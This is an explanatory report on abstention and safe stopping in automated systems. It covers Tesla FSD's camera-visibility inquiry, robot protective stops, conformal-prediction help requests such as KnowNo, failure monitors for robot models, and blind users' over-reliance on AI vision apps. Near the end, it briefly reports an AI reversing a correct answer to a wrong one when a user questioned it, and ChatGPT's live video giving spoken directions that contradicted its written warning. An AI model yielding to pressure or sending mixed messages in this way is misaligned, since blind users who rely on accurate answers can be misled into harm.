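NHTSA asked Tesla for answers by 12 August, but its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes, the alerts, false detections and "Radar Saves Us". As of early December 2026, Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and there appears to have been no recall over this defect. Electrek reports that NHTSA usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027, and then either closes the case or presses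 for a recall.

The public may never see much of what Tesla sent NHTSA. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them and "nefarious actors" could smear its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version. Tesla has a fair claim to protect its software, but the rate at which a safety warning fails is harder to defend as a trade secret, because drivers need it to decide how far to trust the warning.

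### Whose job is it to notice?

Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. FIPA's *tesla granted more time in us investigation into its self driving tech* reproduces a news report of this defence, which covers a separate inquiry into FSD. On this view, the driver is in charge and should take over on entering a fog bank without waiting for an alert.

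That is reasonable for fog the driver can see. It works less well for a camera fault, because the driver watches the road, not the camera's picture. Low sun may blind a camera at one angle while the driver, behind a sun visor, sees the road clearly. The driver then has no reason to suspect that the car has missed the vehicle ahead until it fails to brake, which leaves only a few seconds to react.

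NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in. An alert can warn drivers of the impairment, but whether they know they are responsible depends on what the company has led them to expect.

The July letter quotes 15 public statements, most of them posts by Tesla or Musk, and includes a question about the accuracy of each. In one, Tesla claimed that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about it struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk also shared a video of a driver making espresso with the seat back and the wheel out of reach. Tesla does state on its website, in a footnote in smaller print, that the driver must supervise.

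In 2025, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla about a function that would encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. Topka warned that it could lead drivers to over-rely on the system and accept its mistakes. It would also recommend FSD when a driver was least able to supervise it. Assistance may well make a tired driver safer, but not if it persuades them to keep driving.

None of this measures how much the posts changed anyone's behaviour. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research on what owners believe about FSD in poor visibility and how fast they react when they have to intervene. Those results would be more informative than the posts.

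ChatGPT's live video similarly mixed warnings with encouragement, giving spoken directions despite its written notice. If a company's defence is that the user was supposed to supervise, the user must have a way to do so.

### When stopping is dangerous

A motorway is a bad place to stop, even though stopping is the obvious default for a car that can't see. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports a fatal crash in Mesa, Arizona, in which another vehicle hit a Tesla Model 3 from behind while it was stopped on the freeway with its driver assistance on. A nearly identical death had occurred in Florida weeks earlier. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* also reports that both cars had come to a complete stop.

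A stationary car in a live lane is a hazard whatever made it stop, so these crashes are relevant here even though they are not part of the inquiry into camera vision. A safe default has to suit the place. Slowing early, moving to the shoulder or leaving the road may be better than stopping on the spot. The same problem applies to robots designed to stop when uncertainty is high, though usually at lower speeds.

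Some cars can no longer hand control back to a person. Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA has opened an audit of how Tesla certified it under federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit opened on 3 September, the day Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs. Without controls, a passenger can't take over if the car loses its view, so its default response has to work every time.

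### Where a blind pedestrian differs from a driver

A takeover request relies on the person being able to get the evidence the machine lacks. A sighted driver can usually get it by looking up, and more notice gives them more time to look. A blind pedestrian may have no equivalent way to get it. At a Situation of Uncertainty, a vehicle can arrive in less time after it becomes audible than the pedestrian needs to cross, and more notice would not make it audible any sooner.

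Someone standing on the pavement is usually safe and can stay there, whereas the car in the example had eight seconds before it would hit something. The pedestrian faces no such deadline until they step off the kerb. An assistant can therefore abstain before the crossing at little physical risk, even if its user needs 26 seconds or several minutes to decide.

Once the person is in the road, the advantage disappears. If the assistant said "go" and then loses its view halfway across, saying "I cannot tell" hands back the decision when standing still is dangerous and turning back may be too. Unlike a car under Regulation 157, the assistant can't carry on safely for ten seconds while the person gets ready. It therefore has to check that it can see enough of the road before the person takes the first step.

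A car can also slow itself down if its driver doesn't respond, but an assistant on a phone can only speak, and the user may not hear it over a passing lorry. For a user who is still on the pavement, the equivalent of slowing down is an audible message, given before they begin to cross, that the assistant can't see the road.

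## How do robots decide when to stop or ask for help?

A robot can stop itself, unlike an assistant on a phone. Factory robots stop when a sensor detects a person nearby. Some newer robots that follow instructions in ordinary language also pause to ask what a person meant. Researchers are also building monitors that raise an alarm when a robot starts to fail at a task.

### The protective stop

A protective stop halts a robot to prevent injury but keeps the robot's place in its program so that it can restart easily. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging industrial data, takes this definition from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The foundation says the 2011 edition required every robot to have at least one protective stop that an external safety device could trigger. The current edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025),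 keeps a clause on protective stops and adds requirements for robots that share a space with workers.

A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening. It stops the robot when anything breaks a beam. It doesn't identify the object, so the robot stops for a worker, a trolley or something nobody expected.

Some safety devices also work independently of the robot's program. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a "limiting device" in its technical manual that keeps a robot within a set space by stopping all its motion, whatever the program is doing. So a bug in the software that plans the robot's movements can't disable the stop.

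Robots that work near people often use speed and separation monitoring. At a minimum, the robot stops when someone enters the monitored area and may resume once everyone has left. Some robots slow down when a worker enters an outer zone and stop if the worker comes closer.

The zone has to be large enough for the robot to stop in time. Suppose a worker walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second. The monitor takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.4 seconds. The worker covers 0.8 metres in that half-second and the arm covers 0.3, so the monitor must detect the worker when they are at least 1.1 metres apart. Sensors can cover that much floor completely, whereas the all-clear at the kerb had to cover 143 metres of road.

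### Why the default is to stop

A moving robot arm can injure someone, whereas stopping it usually only delays production. Engineers therefore design the safety circuit so that the robot needs a continuous signal to keep moving. A typical light curtain sends 24 volts while the opening is clear and zero volts when something breaks a beam. A cut cable also produces zero volts, so it stops the robot too.

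According to the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, the company's robots immediately cut their own power if they exceed a safety limit or their safety controls develop a fault. They do so even though the arm may leave its planned path as it brakes.

Unlike a robot that stops by default, a vision assistant that speaks only when it detects a hazard lets the user keep moving if the phone dies, because silence is also its signal that the path is clear.

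A sensor can also work correctly and still give a "clear" signal while someone is within the robot's reach. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor correctly detected an unbroken beam and signalled the robot to resume, and the robot hit the worker. OSHA's manual permits an automatic restart only when the system can confirm that no workers are in the space.

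Stopping can also cause harm, for example if the arm has already pinned someone against a post. The 2025 standard has a clause on moving a robot without drive power, which could help rescuers free a trapped worker.

ISO wrote the standard for workplaces where only working adults are present. In the companion part on complete installations, ISO (2025) excludes consumer products and aids for physically impaired people, so the standard does not bind makers of vision assistants. Its principles may still be useful to them. ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that the principles can apply to robots outside industry.

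### Asking when several actions seem right

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire, and a light curtain would not help the robot choose the right bowl.

KnowNo has a language model write four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo reads the probability of each letter. These probabilities are the model's confidence in each option, but they may be too high or too low.

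KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to decide how much confidence is enough. With 400 examples and an error target of 5%, it works like this:

1. Developers collect 400 requests like those the robot will receive and label the right action for each.
2. They give each request a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. A high score means that the model considered the right action unlikely.
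3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(400 + 1) × (1 − 0.05)⌉ = 381, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For each new request, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

Suppose the 381st smallest score is 0.72. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.28. The confidences below are invented.

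| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| C. Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| D. Open the drawer | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| **What the robot does** | Asks whether to use A or B | Does A |

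The 381st score comes from a counting argument. If a new request comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions among theirs. The robot keeps the right action when the score falls in one of the first 381 positions, which has a probability of 381/401, or just over 95%. Using the 380th score would give 94.8%, which is slightly too low.

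This argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. A poor model often gives the right action a low probability, which raises q, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

Many tasks take several steps, and a robot that was right 95% of the time at each step would often get at least one wrong. For these tasks, Ren and colleagues score each example by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right action, so that the 95% applies to the whole task.

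### How often KnowNo succeeded and how often it asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM-2L, a Google language model. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the model had been told only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen responded to ambiguous or potentially unsafe requests.

The researchers compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked for help and with a simpler method. The simpler method adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a chosen level. The researchers set that level so that KnowNo and the simpler method would choose the right plan equally often in simulation.

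| Test | Method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting | Simpler method | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting | Never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
| Kitchen | Never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

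Asking for help almost doubled the success rate in food sorting, but the robot asked at least once in 92% of the trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby almost all the time. In the kitchen planning test, GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. It still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help 86% of the time.

In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. A vision assistant can't make the first assumption, because misreading the picture is one of its main risks.

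### What the guarantee covers

The 95% is an average over many requests like the examples, and errors may be more common when the robot acts alone. Suppose a robot with a 5% error target gets 1,000 requests and asks for help with 670 of them, the same share as in the kitchen. It may exclude the right action up to 50 times on average. If all 50 errors occur among the 330 requests where it doesn't ask, it will be wrong about 15% of the time when it acts alone.

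If none of the robot's options is right, asking for help reduces the damage because the person can stop the robot. This is why Ren and colleagues have to assume that the person gives accurate help.

The average also covers all the sets of 400 examples that the developers might have collected, and about one set in 100 would give a true rate below roughly 92%. Ren and colleagues allow for this by using a stricter threshold. To be 99% sure of reaching 95% with 400 examples, developers would use the 390th score instead of the 381st, and the robot would ask for help more often.

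Very low error rates need many more labelled examples. With N examples, the smallest error target the method can meet without keeping every option is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.25% for 400 examples. A target of one in 10,000, the threshold for saying "safe" in the earlier cost example, needs at least 9,999 examples. With only 400, the robot would have to keep every option and ask for help every time.

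### When the surroundings change

These guarantees don't hold if new requests differ from the examples used for calibration. A robot calibrated in one kitchen may encounter different objects in another, and a vision assistant calibrated on sunny junctions may be used on a dark road in the rain. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which uses conformal prediction to translate instructions into formal rules for robots, states that its guarantee doesn't hold after such a change, although its system still performed reasonably well.

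Good results in a new setting are encouraging, but they don't restore the guarantee. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model so that conformal prediction would leave fewer options. With a 95% target, the model asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training.

The researchers then tested both versions in 80 scenarios with a different layout and new objects, without recalibrating. Counting plans made with help, the model with ordinary training produced correct plans 95.1% of the time, and the researchers' version 98.1%. But with only 80 scenarios, a true rate of 90% could have produced the lower figure. The model received written descriptions of where the objects were, so the test didn't involve reading a camera image.

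Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, add a safety margin instead. Their method predicts where other moving objects will go and uses conformal prediction to draw a region around each prediction. The robot plans a path that avoids these regions. If C is the usual threshold and r is the size of the change in conditions, the new threshold is

C_robust = C + Δ(r)

where Δ(r) is an extra margin that depends on r. A bigger change makes the regions wider, so the robot keeps a greater distance.

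The researchers simulated a corridor with two moving obstacles and gradually changed where the obstacles were heading. A robot that kept its original threshold and planned its whole route at the start had frequent safety violations. Replanning at every step reduced collisions, even when the prediction regions were wrong. With the extra margin, the robot met its 90% target in all ten altered settings.

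Finding r is difficult. Rahaman and colleagues estimate it from data collected in the new conditions or in similar ones, and they acknowledge that it can't be known without prior information. Their method also needs a measurable quantity that tracks the change, such as traffic density or visibility. A phone could measure how dark a street is, but it couldn't infer from that how many cars are hidden behind a parked van.

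Other methods adjust the threshold as the robot runs, but they guarantee only an average error rate over time. The robot could make several errors just after conditions change, any of which could kill a pedestrian, and still meet its target later.

### Catching a failure as it happens

A robot can choose the right action and still fail to carry it out, for example by dropping a pot halfway to the stove. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed at 80% to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of new ones. A monitor that detects failures therefore has to work on tasks it has never encountered.

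SAFE's monitor reads the numbers in the model's last layer just before the model turns them into movements. During failures, these numbers tended to fall in the same region, even across different tasks. A small network, trained on successful and failed attempts, converts the numbers into a failure score and updates it as the robot works. If the score passes a threshold, the robot can stop, or a person can take over.

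The table shows how well several signals separated failures from successes in simulation. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the model's output tokens | 48% | 55% |
| Variation among ten sampled movements, by clustering | 69% | 69% |
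| SAFE, simple network | 81% | 78% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 82% | 77% |

The token-probability figures come from the two models that produce tokens, while the other figures are averages over four tests. These results are a reason not to use a model's raw output probabilities to decide when to abstain. But *INSIGHT* (2025) found that token-level uncertainty could be useful for deciding when a robot should ask for help, particularly when a trained network tracked how that uncertainty changed over time. Averaging the uncertainty into a single number may remove the pattern that shows something is going wrong.

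SAFE also uses conformal prediction to set its threshold, this time from successful attempts. The developer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate, and the threshold varies during the task so that no more than that share of new successful attempts should set off the alarm. The method does not limit how many failures the monitor will miss.

Suppose a monitor scores each of a robot's attempts for signs of failure. The scores for failed and successful attempts follow bell curves of the same width, and a failure outscores a success 78% of the time. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor would catch only about 29% of failures. Allowing 20% false alarms would raise that to about 60%. At that setting, if half of 100 attempts failed, the monitor would catch 30 failures, miss 20 and interrupt 10 attempts that were going well.

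The false-alarm limit also depends on familiar conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that developers have no examples of new tasks when they set the threshold. In its tests, successful attempts scored similarly on familiar and new tasks, which suggests that the threshold would carry over. However, a very different task could still push the false-alarm rate above the limit.

### How early is the alarm?

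An alarm is of little use if it comes after a robot has dropped a pot, as is a camera warning that comes too late to prevent a car crash. Monitors set to raise alarms earlier usually raise more false ones, so researchers test them at many settings and compare their accuracy with how soon they react.

SAFE learns only from whether each attempt failed, not from when the failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) addresses this by scoring each moment separately and comparing the time of the alarm with the start of the failure. The robot's planning cycle also limits how often a monitor gets new information. π₀, one model in the FailureSpot tests, plans 50 movements at a time and carries out five before planning again, so a monitor that reads the model's internal numbers gets an update only once every five movements.

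*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two monitors and raises an alarm if either one does. One reliably detects many failures, including those where the robot moves dangerously, while the other can react sooner because it doesn't have to wait for erratic movement. Together they catch more failures, but they can also raise more false alarms. If each monitor gave false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, the pair could do so in up to 10%.

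Detecting a failure is easier than identifying its type. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a monitor could do both, naming the type of failure after its first alarm. On real robots, different versions of the monitor named the right type 54% to 57% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 13% to 22% of the time on new tasks, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. A robot can stop without knowing what went wrong, but a diagnosis this unreliable would be little help to a person who has to fix the problem.

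### Recognising danger in a picture

These monitors detect that a robot is failing at its task, but a robot can also hurt someone by completing its task. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models recognise such dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presented the first of these benchmarks, along with "robot constitutions", written safety rules for a model to follow. The researchers found that automatically revising these rules could bring a model's answers closer to the benchmark's.

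*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0. One part describes injury scenarios in text, another shows them in video, and the third uses images to test whether a model respects physical limits in its safety instructions. The scenarios are based on real injury reports and on safety standards such as ISO 10218. The reports come from a collection that grows by about 500,000 injuries a year, so they include rare accidents that a developer might never think to test.

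AI models generated the images and videos from written descriptions. Generated scenes can test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, but the results may not hold for the tilted, blurred footage that blind people often film. A test of whether a model can certify safety would also need scenes where the danger is outside the frame and the right answer is "I cannot tell".

### Advising a person who is already moving

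KnowNo works because the person it asks has the missing information, such as which bowl they meant. A blind person at a kerb usually doesn't know whether it is safe to cross, so if "safe" and "unsafe" both pass the threshold, asking them to choose between the two is useless. The assistant can still ask for something the person can provide, such as a view of the road to the left.

A spoken "stop" also takes effect much more slowly than a robot's brakes. Suppose someone walks at 1.2 metres per second towards the top of a staircase. The assistant needs one second to detect the stairs and half a second to say "stop", and the person takes another second to react and stop. They may walk up to 3 metres in that time, so they wouldn't stop in time for stairs 2 metres ahead unless they found the edge with their cane first.

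If an assistant detects 90% of hazards in time but its user hears and acts on only 85% of the warnings, the user stops before about 77% of the hazards. A robot's protective stop avoids the loss from unheeded warnings because it doesn't depend on anyone hearing an alarm.

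## How is over-reliance measured, and how common is it among blind users?

Whether a wrong answer hurts anyone depends on what the user does next. A user who is wrongly told "It is clear" may step in front of a car if they believe it, but comes to no harm if they doubt it and wait. Over-reliance means accepting or acting on a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one.

The most direct evidence on blind users comes from a study of 12 people identifying groceries at home, who missed about half of the app's errors. Nobody appears to have measured how often blind pedestrians act on an app's mistaken report that the way is clear.

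### What a trust score leaves out

Reliance is a behavior, and it can differ from how much a person trusts an assistant. Asking people about their trust is the easiest way to study reliance, but their answers may not reflect what they do.

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, watched six blind people read Twitter posts with automatic picture captions. One participant said she trusted the captions only 50% and checked photos with her daughter before sharing them. She then heard a photo of Hillary Clinton described as a man doing a skateboard trick. She said she probably would have shared it, thinking it showed a skateboarder.

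A trust score also doesn't separate trust in an assistant's right answers from trust in its wrong ones. Two people may both rate an assistant 4 out of 5, even though one catches most of its mistakes and the other accepts everything. To see the difference, researchers have to count how many wrong answers each person accepts.

People also can't lower their trust ratings for errors they never notice. In the two-week diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, low trust ratings typically followed wrong answers that participants had checked immediately, by acting on them or asking a sighted person.

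### Counting what people do

In an invented example, a user hears 200 answers, 160 right and 40 wrong, and the assistant says "I cannot tell" another 50 times. Researchers record what the user does each time.

| What the user does | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it, or acts anyway | 152 | 24 | 30 |
| Rejects it, or holds back | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 50 |

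Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 8 of 160, or 5%.

A single accuracy figure would hide over-reliance. The user makes the right choice on 168 of the 200 answers, or 84%, but accepting every answer would score 80%.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart, splits the same figures differently. Let R be the share of right answers the user accepts (0.95) and W the share of wrong answers the user accepts (0.60). The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.60) is 0.253. Then

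d′ = z(R) − z(W) = 1.645 − 0.253 ≈ 1.39

c = −[z(R) + z(W)]/2 = −(1.645 + 0.253)/2 ≈ −0.95

The first number, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The second, c (the criterion), measures how readily the user accepts answers, whether right or wrong. Zero means the user leans neither way, and a negative value means they lean towards accepting. This user can spot some errors but tends to accept most answers.

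Suppose a company tries to reduce over-reliance by adding a general warning that makes the user more suspicious of every answer. If c moves to zero and d′ stays the same, over-reliance falls from 60% to 24%, but under-reliance rises from 5% to 24%. The user accepts about 14 fewer wrong answers and rejects about 31 more right ones. That may be a good trade when the answers are about medicine doses, but a bad one when they are about shirt colours.

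If the company gives the user a better way to check, and this raises d′ to 2.5, over-reliance could fall to 20% while under-reliance stays at 5%.

These measures are imprecise unless they are based on many wrong answers. With only 40, the true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. The formulas also fail if a user accepts every correct answer or every wrong one, because z is then infinite, so researchers have to adjust the figures slightly.

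The third column shows that the user acted anyway after 60% of the abstentions. The case for abstaining depended partly on this rate in the earlier calculation. Acting anyway can be reasonable, because the user may have found the answer with a cane or by listening. Researchers therefore need to know how often the same person goes ahead without an assistant. If that rate is also 60%, "I cannot tell" had no effect on how often the person acted, whereas a rate of 90% would mean the abstentions made the person more careful.

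### How closely trust tracks reliance

Trust scores are still useful if they predict behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether they do, but did not specifically recruit blind people. Sixty members of the public with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms.

Each person worked through 30 problems. On each one, they chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and then made a final decision. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

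The researchers looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. They counted over-reliance when the person switched to a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance when the person didn't switch to a right one. This is stricter than the count in the table above because it excludes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so weren't relying on it. It also suits blind users less well, because someone holding two tins that feel identical may have no first answer to switch from.

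Across the three versions of the experiment, higher trust correlated with more over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and less under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

A trust score can suggest which mistake a person is more likely to make, but it can't replace counting the mistakes. Doctors with high trust still rejected about three-quarters of the misdiagnoses. The researchers calculated the correlations from groups of decisions sorted by trust level, which smooths out differences between people, so a single person's next decision is harder to predict than those figures suggest.

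The participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's performance. A blind person will find out if they board the wrong bus, but if they cross a street safely because a driver braked, they may never learn that the assistant was wrong and may trust it more afterward.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to reduce over-reliance by changing what the AI did when a person's trust was above 8. Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% when the AI gave reasons its answer might be wrong. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced it. That pause would be reasonable before someone takes a pill, but at a kerb the answer would be out of date before the user could act on it.

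An assistant would also need to know how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour during the task, but their estimates weren't accurate enough to identify when trust was high or low.

### Explaining away a wrong caption

The six people in MacLeod and colleagues' first study heard 14 posts, four of which had completely wrong captions. The researchers told them that a computer had written the captions and that some would be wrong. The captions could include phrases such as "I'm not really sure".

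Participants still tended to assume that a strange caption was right and tried to explain how it fit the post. One post was about why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. One participant suggested the picture showed a tennis player who might be gay. Another wondered if the linked article would explain the racquet.

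The woman who heard about the skateboarder did the same. The post was about people who say "our best days are behind us", and she assumed the man was old.

A blind pedestrian could explain away evidence in a similar way. If the assistant says "I see no cars" and the pedestrian hears an engine, they might decide that it belongs to a parked van. The study was about social media, so it doesn't show how often this happens on a street, where people have more reason to be careful.

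MacLeod and colleagues followed up with an online experiment in which 100 blind or visually impaired people read ten posts. Participants rated their overall trust in the captions at 3.9 out of 5. On a separate three-point scale, their trust averaged 2.0 for captions that fitted the post and 1.9 for the four that clashed with it, all of which were wrong.

Captions that fit the post could also be wrong. One post about wildlife photographs had a caption describing a bear swimming, but the picture showed two otters. A person who checks captions by whether they make sense would have no reason to doubt that one. Modern models write far more fluent and detailed descriptions than the software in that study did, so more of their errors may be plausible in this way.

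The experiment also tested different ways of wording the software's confidence. But participants only rated the captions and didn't act on them, so the results don't give a rate of over-reliance.

### Missing half the errors

A later study has a design much closer to the worked table. For *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) sent 15 grocery products and a phone to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. Each participant photographed a product, heard the app name it and judged whether the name was right. They went through all the products twice, for 30 trials each.

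The app was right 76% of the time. On average, each participant accepted 3.67 wrong names and rejected 3.17. They accepted 21.83 right names and rejected 0.83. Applying the formulas above to these averages gives over-reliance of about 54%, under-reliance of about 4%, a d′ of 1.7 and a criterion of −0.94. The participants therefore leaned towards acceptance about as strongly as the invented user.

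Participants caught 49% of the errors on average, but they varied widely. The standard deviation was 32 percentage points, so a few may have caught nearly all of the errors and others hardly any.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the trials where they accepted a correct name and 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. An app that asked "Are you sure?" after each answer would therefore catch few of these mistakes. Most participants also disagreed that spotting errors was difficult.

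Practice didn't help people catch more errors. In the second round, they decided faster, in 4.22 seconds instead of 6.75, but caught 46% of the errors, compared with 51% in the first, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Participants found errors easiest to catch when another sense contradicted the app. One could tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because broth is more liquid. Another had two cans of flavoured water that felt the same, and noticed a mistake only when the app called both apricot. How often people miss errors therefore depends heavily on the objects, and a test with more tins of identical shape would make people look more gullible.

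People in the study may have been more alert than usual because they knew they were looking for errors and the experimenter asked for a verdict on every name. In interviews beforehand, many had described accepting an app's answers without checking, and one said, "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it."

The app also said "Don't know" when its confidence was low, which happened 216 times in the study. Participants turned the object to show another side in 119 of those cases and tried again without changing anything in only ten. This is encouraging because most people responded to an abstention by collecting better evidence.

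However, participants were told to keep taking photos until the app named something, so the study can't show how often people would have guessed, given up or asked someone else.

Retaking a photo after each "Don't know" can also weaken the protection of abstaining. Suppose each photo has a 70% chance of "Don't know", a 20% chance of a right name and a 10% chance of a wrong one. Someone who keeps taking photos until the app names something will get a wrong name a third of the time. The abstentions help only if the new photos are better than the old ones.

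### High trust in everyday use

Testing people with groceries on a table is very different from daily life, where they choose their own questions. In a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, participants rated their trust in the app after using it. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, from 60 diary entries by six of the participants, whose average trust was 3.75 out of 5. The average for all 20 participants was 3.76.

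Only 26 of the 446 ratings (6%) were in the bottom two levels, yet 26% of the app's answers to answerable questions contained false information. This gap is wide enough to suggest that many errors went unnoticed, even though the two percentages measure different things. Each rating covered a whole entry, including the first description of the photo, which was nearly always accurate, so a participant could reasonably trust an entry that contained one small mistake.

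Participants noticed some errors themselves. One was given the wrong seat number for a plane, found out while boarding, and gave the app the lowest possible satisfaction score. People also used the app to identify medicines and confirm doses, and they are less likely to notice a wrong dose.

The researchers had rightly told participants not to make critical decisions based on the app alone, so nobody can tell from the diary how many would have taken a wrong dose without that instruction. All the participants were also experienced users of such apps. Beginners might check less, because they haven't learned where the apps fail, or more, because they haven't learned to rely on them.

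### How people check

Many blind users know that these apps make mistakes and have worked out ways to catch them. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people who used such apps daily or weekly.

Many blind users tried an app first on things they already knew. One asked Be My AI to describe a familiar bar, and it named brands that the bar didn't sell. Others used touch or sound. An app told one person that a package might be ice pops, but the person could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Another shook cans to tell beans from tomatoes.

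For important tasks, people asked a sighted person they trusted. They also compared apps, although this didn't always give them a clear answer. Agreement between apps can also mislead, because several have used models from the same family and may make the same mistakes.

These checks work when the user has other evidence. Participants avoided asking about things they couldn't check, such as stains on clothes. The state of a quiet road can be just as hard to check, and the user may not be able to put the question off.

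Interviews also can't show how many errors people miss, because people can only describe the ones they caught. A participant who describes catching ten errors may have missed many more or only a few.

Some low-vision users can check a vision assistant's output against what they see, which totally blind people cannot do. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), people with low vision used a phone app outdoors that highlighted objects in the camera's view. All of them noticed errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see. A study that averages low-vision and totally blind participants together may therefore overstate how well totally blind people can catch errors.

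### Caution with medicine and blame for bad photos

People say they take more care when more is at stake. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one participant said of medicine, "I will double-check," but didn't mind whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. Another scanned a tin's barcode, then checked that the AI's description matched. A third would hang up and call a human volunteer if the AI was "acting weird" about money or a document.

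These are sensible habits, and the barcode is an especially good check because it doesn't depend on the model's reading of the picture. But the researchers interviewed only six people and heard about their intentions, which may not match what they do. The woman who would have shared the Clinton photo, for example, also had a rule about checking first.

Some of the ways users check an AI's answers are less reliable than they seem. One participant took three or four photos from different angles and believed the answer if it stayed the same, but a model can repeat a mistake. Another liked to ask "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and had heard the AI correct itself to maroon. In the ChatGPT live-video study, the same kind of question led the AI to change a right answer to a wrong one.

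Participants in Sakib and colleagues' study also tended to blame themselves when the AI failed. One said "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that the AI couldn't identify an object if the lighting or distance was wrong.

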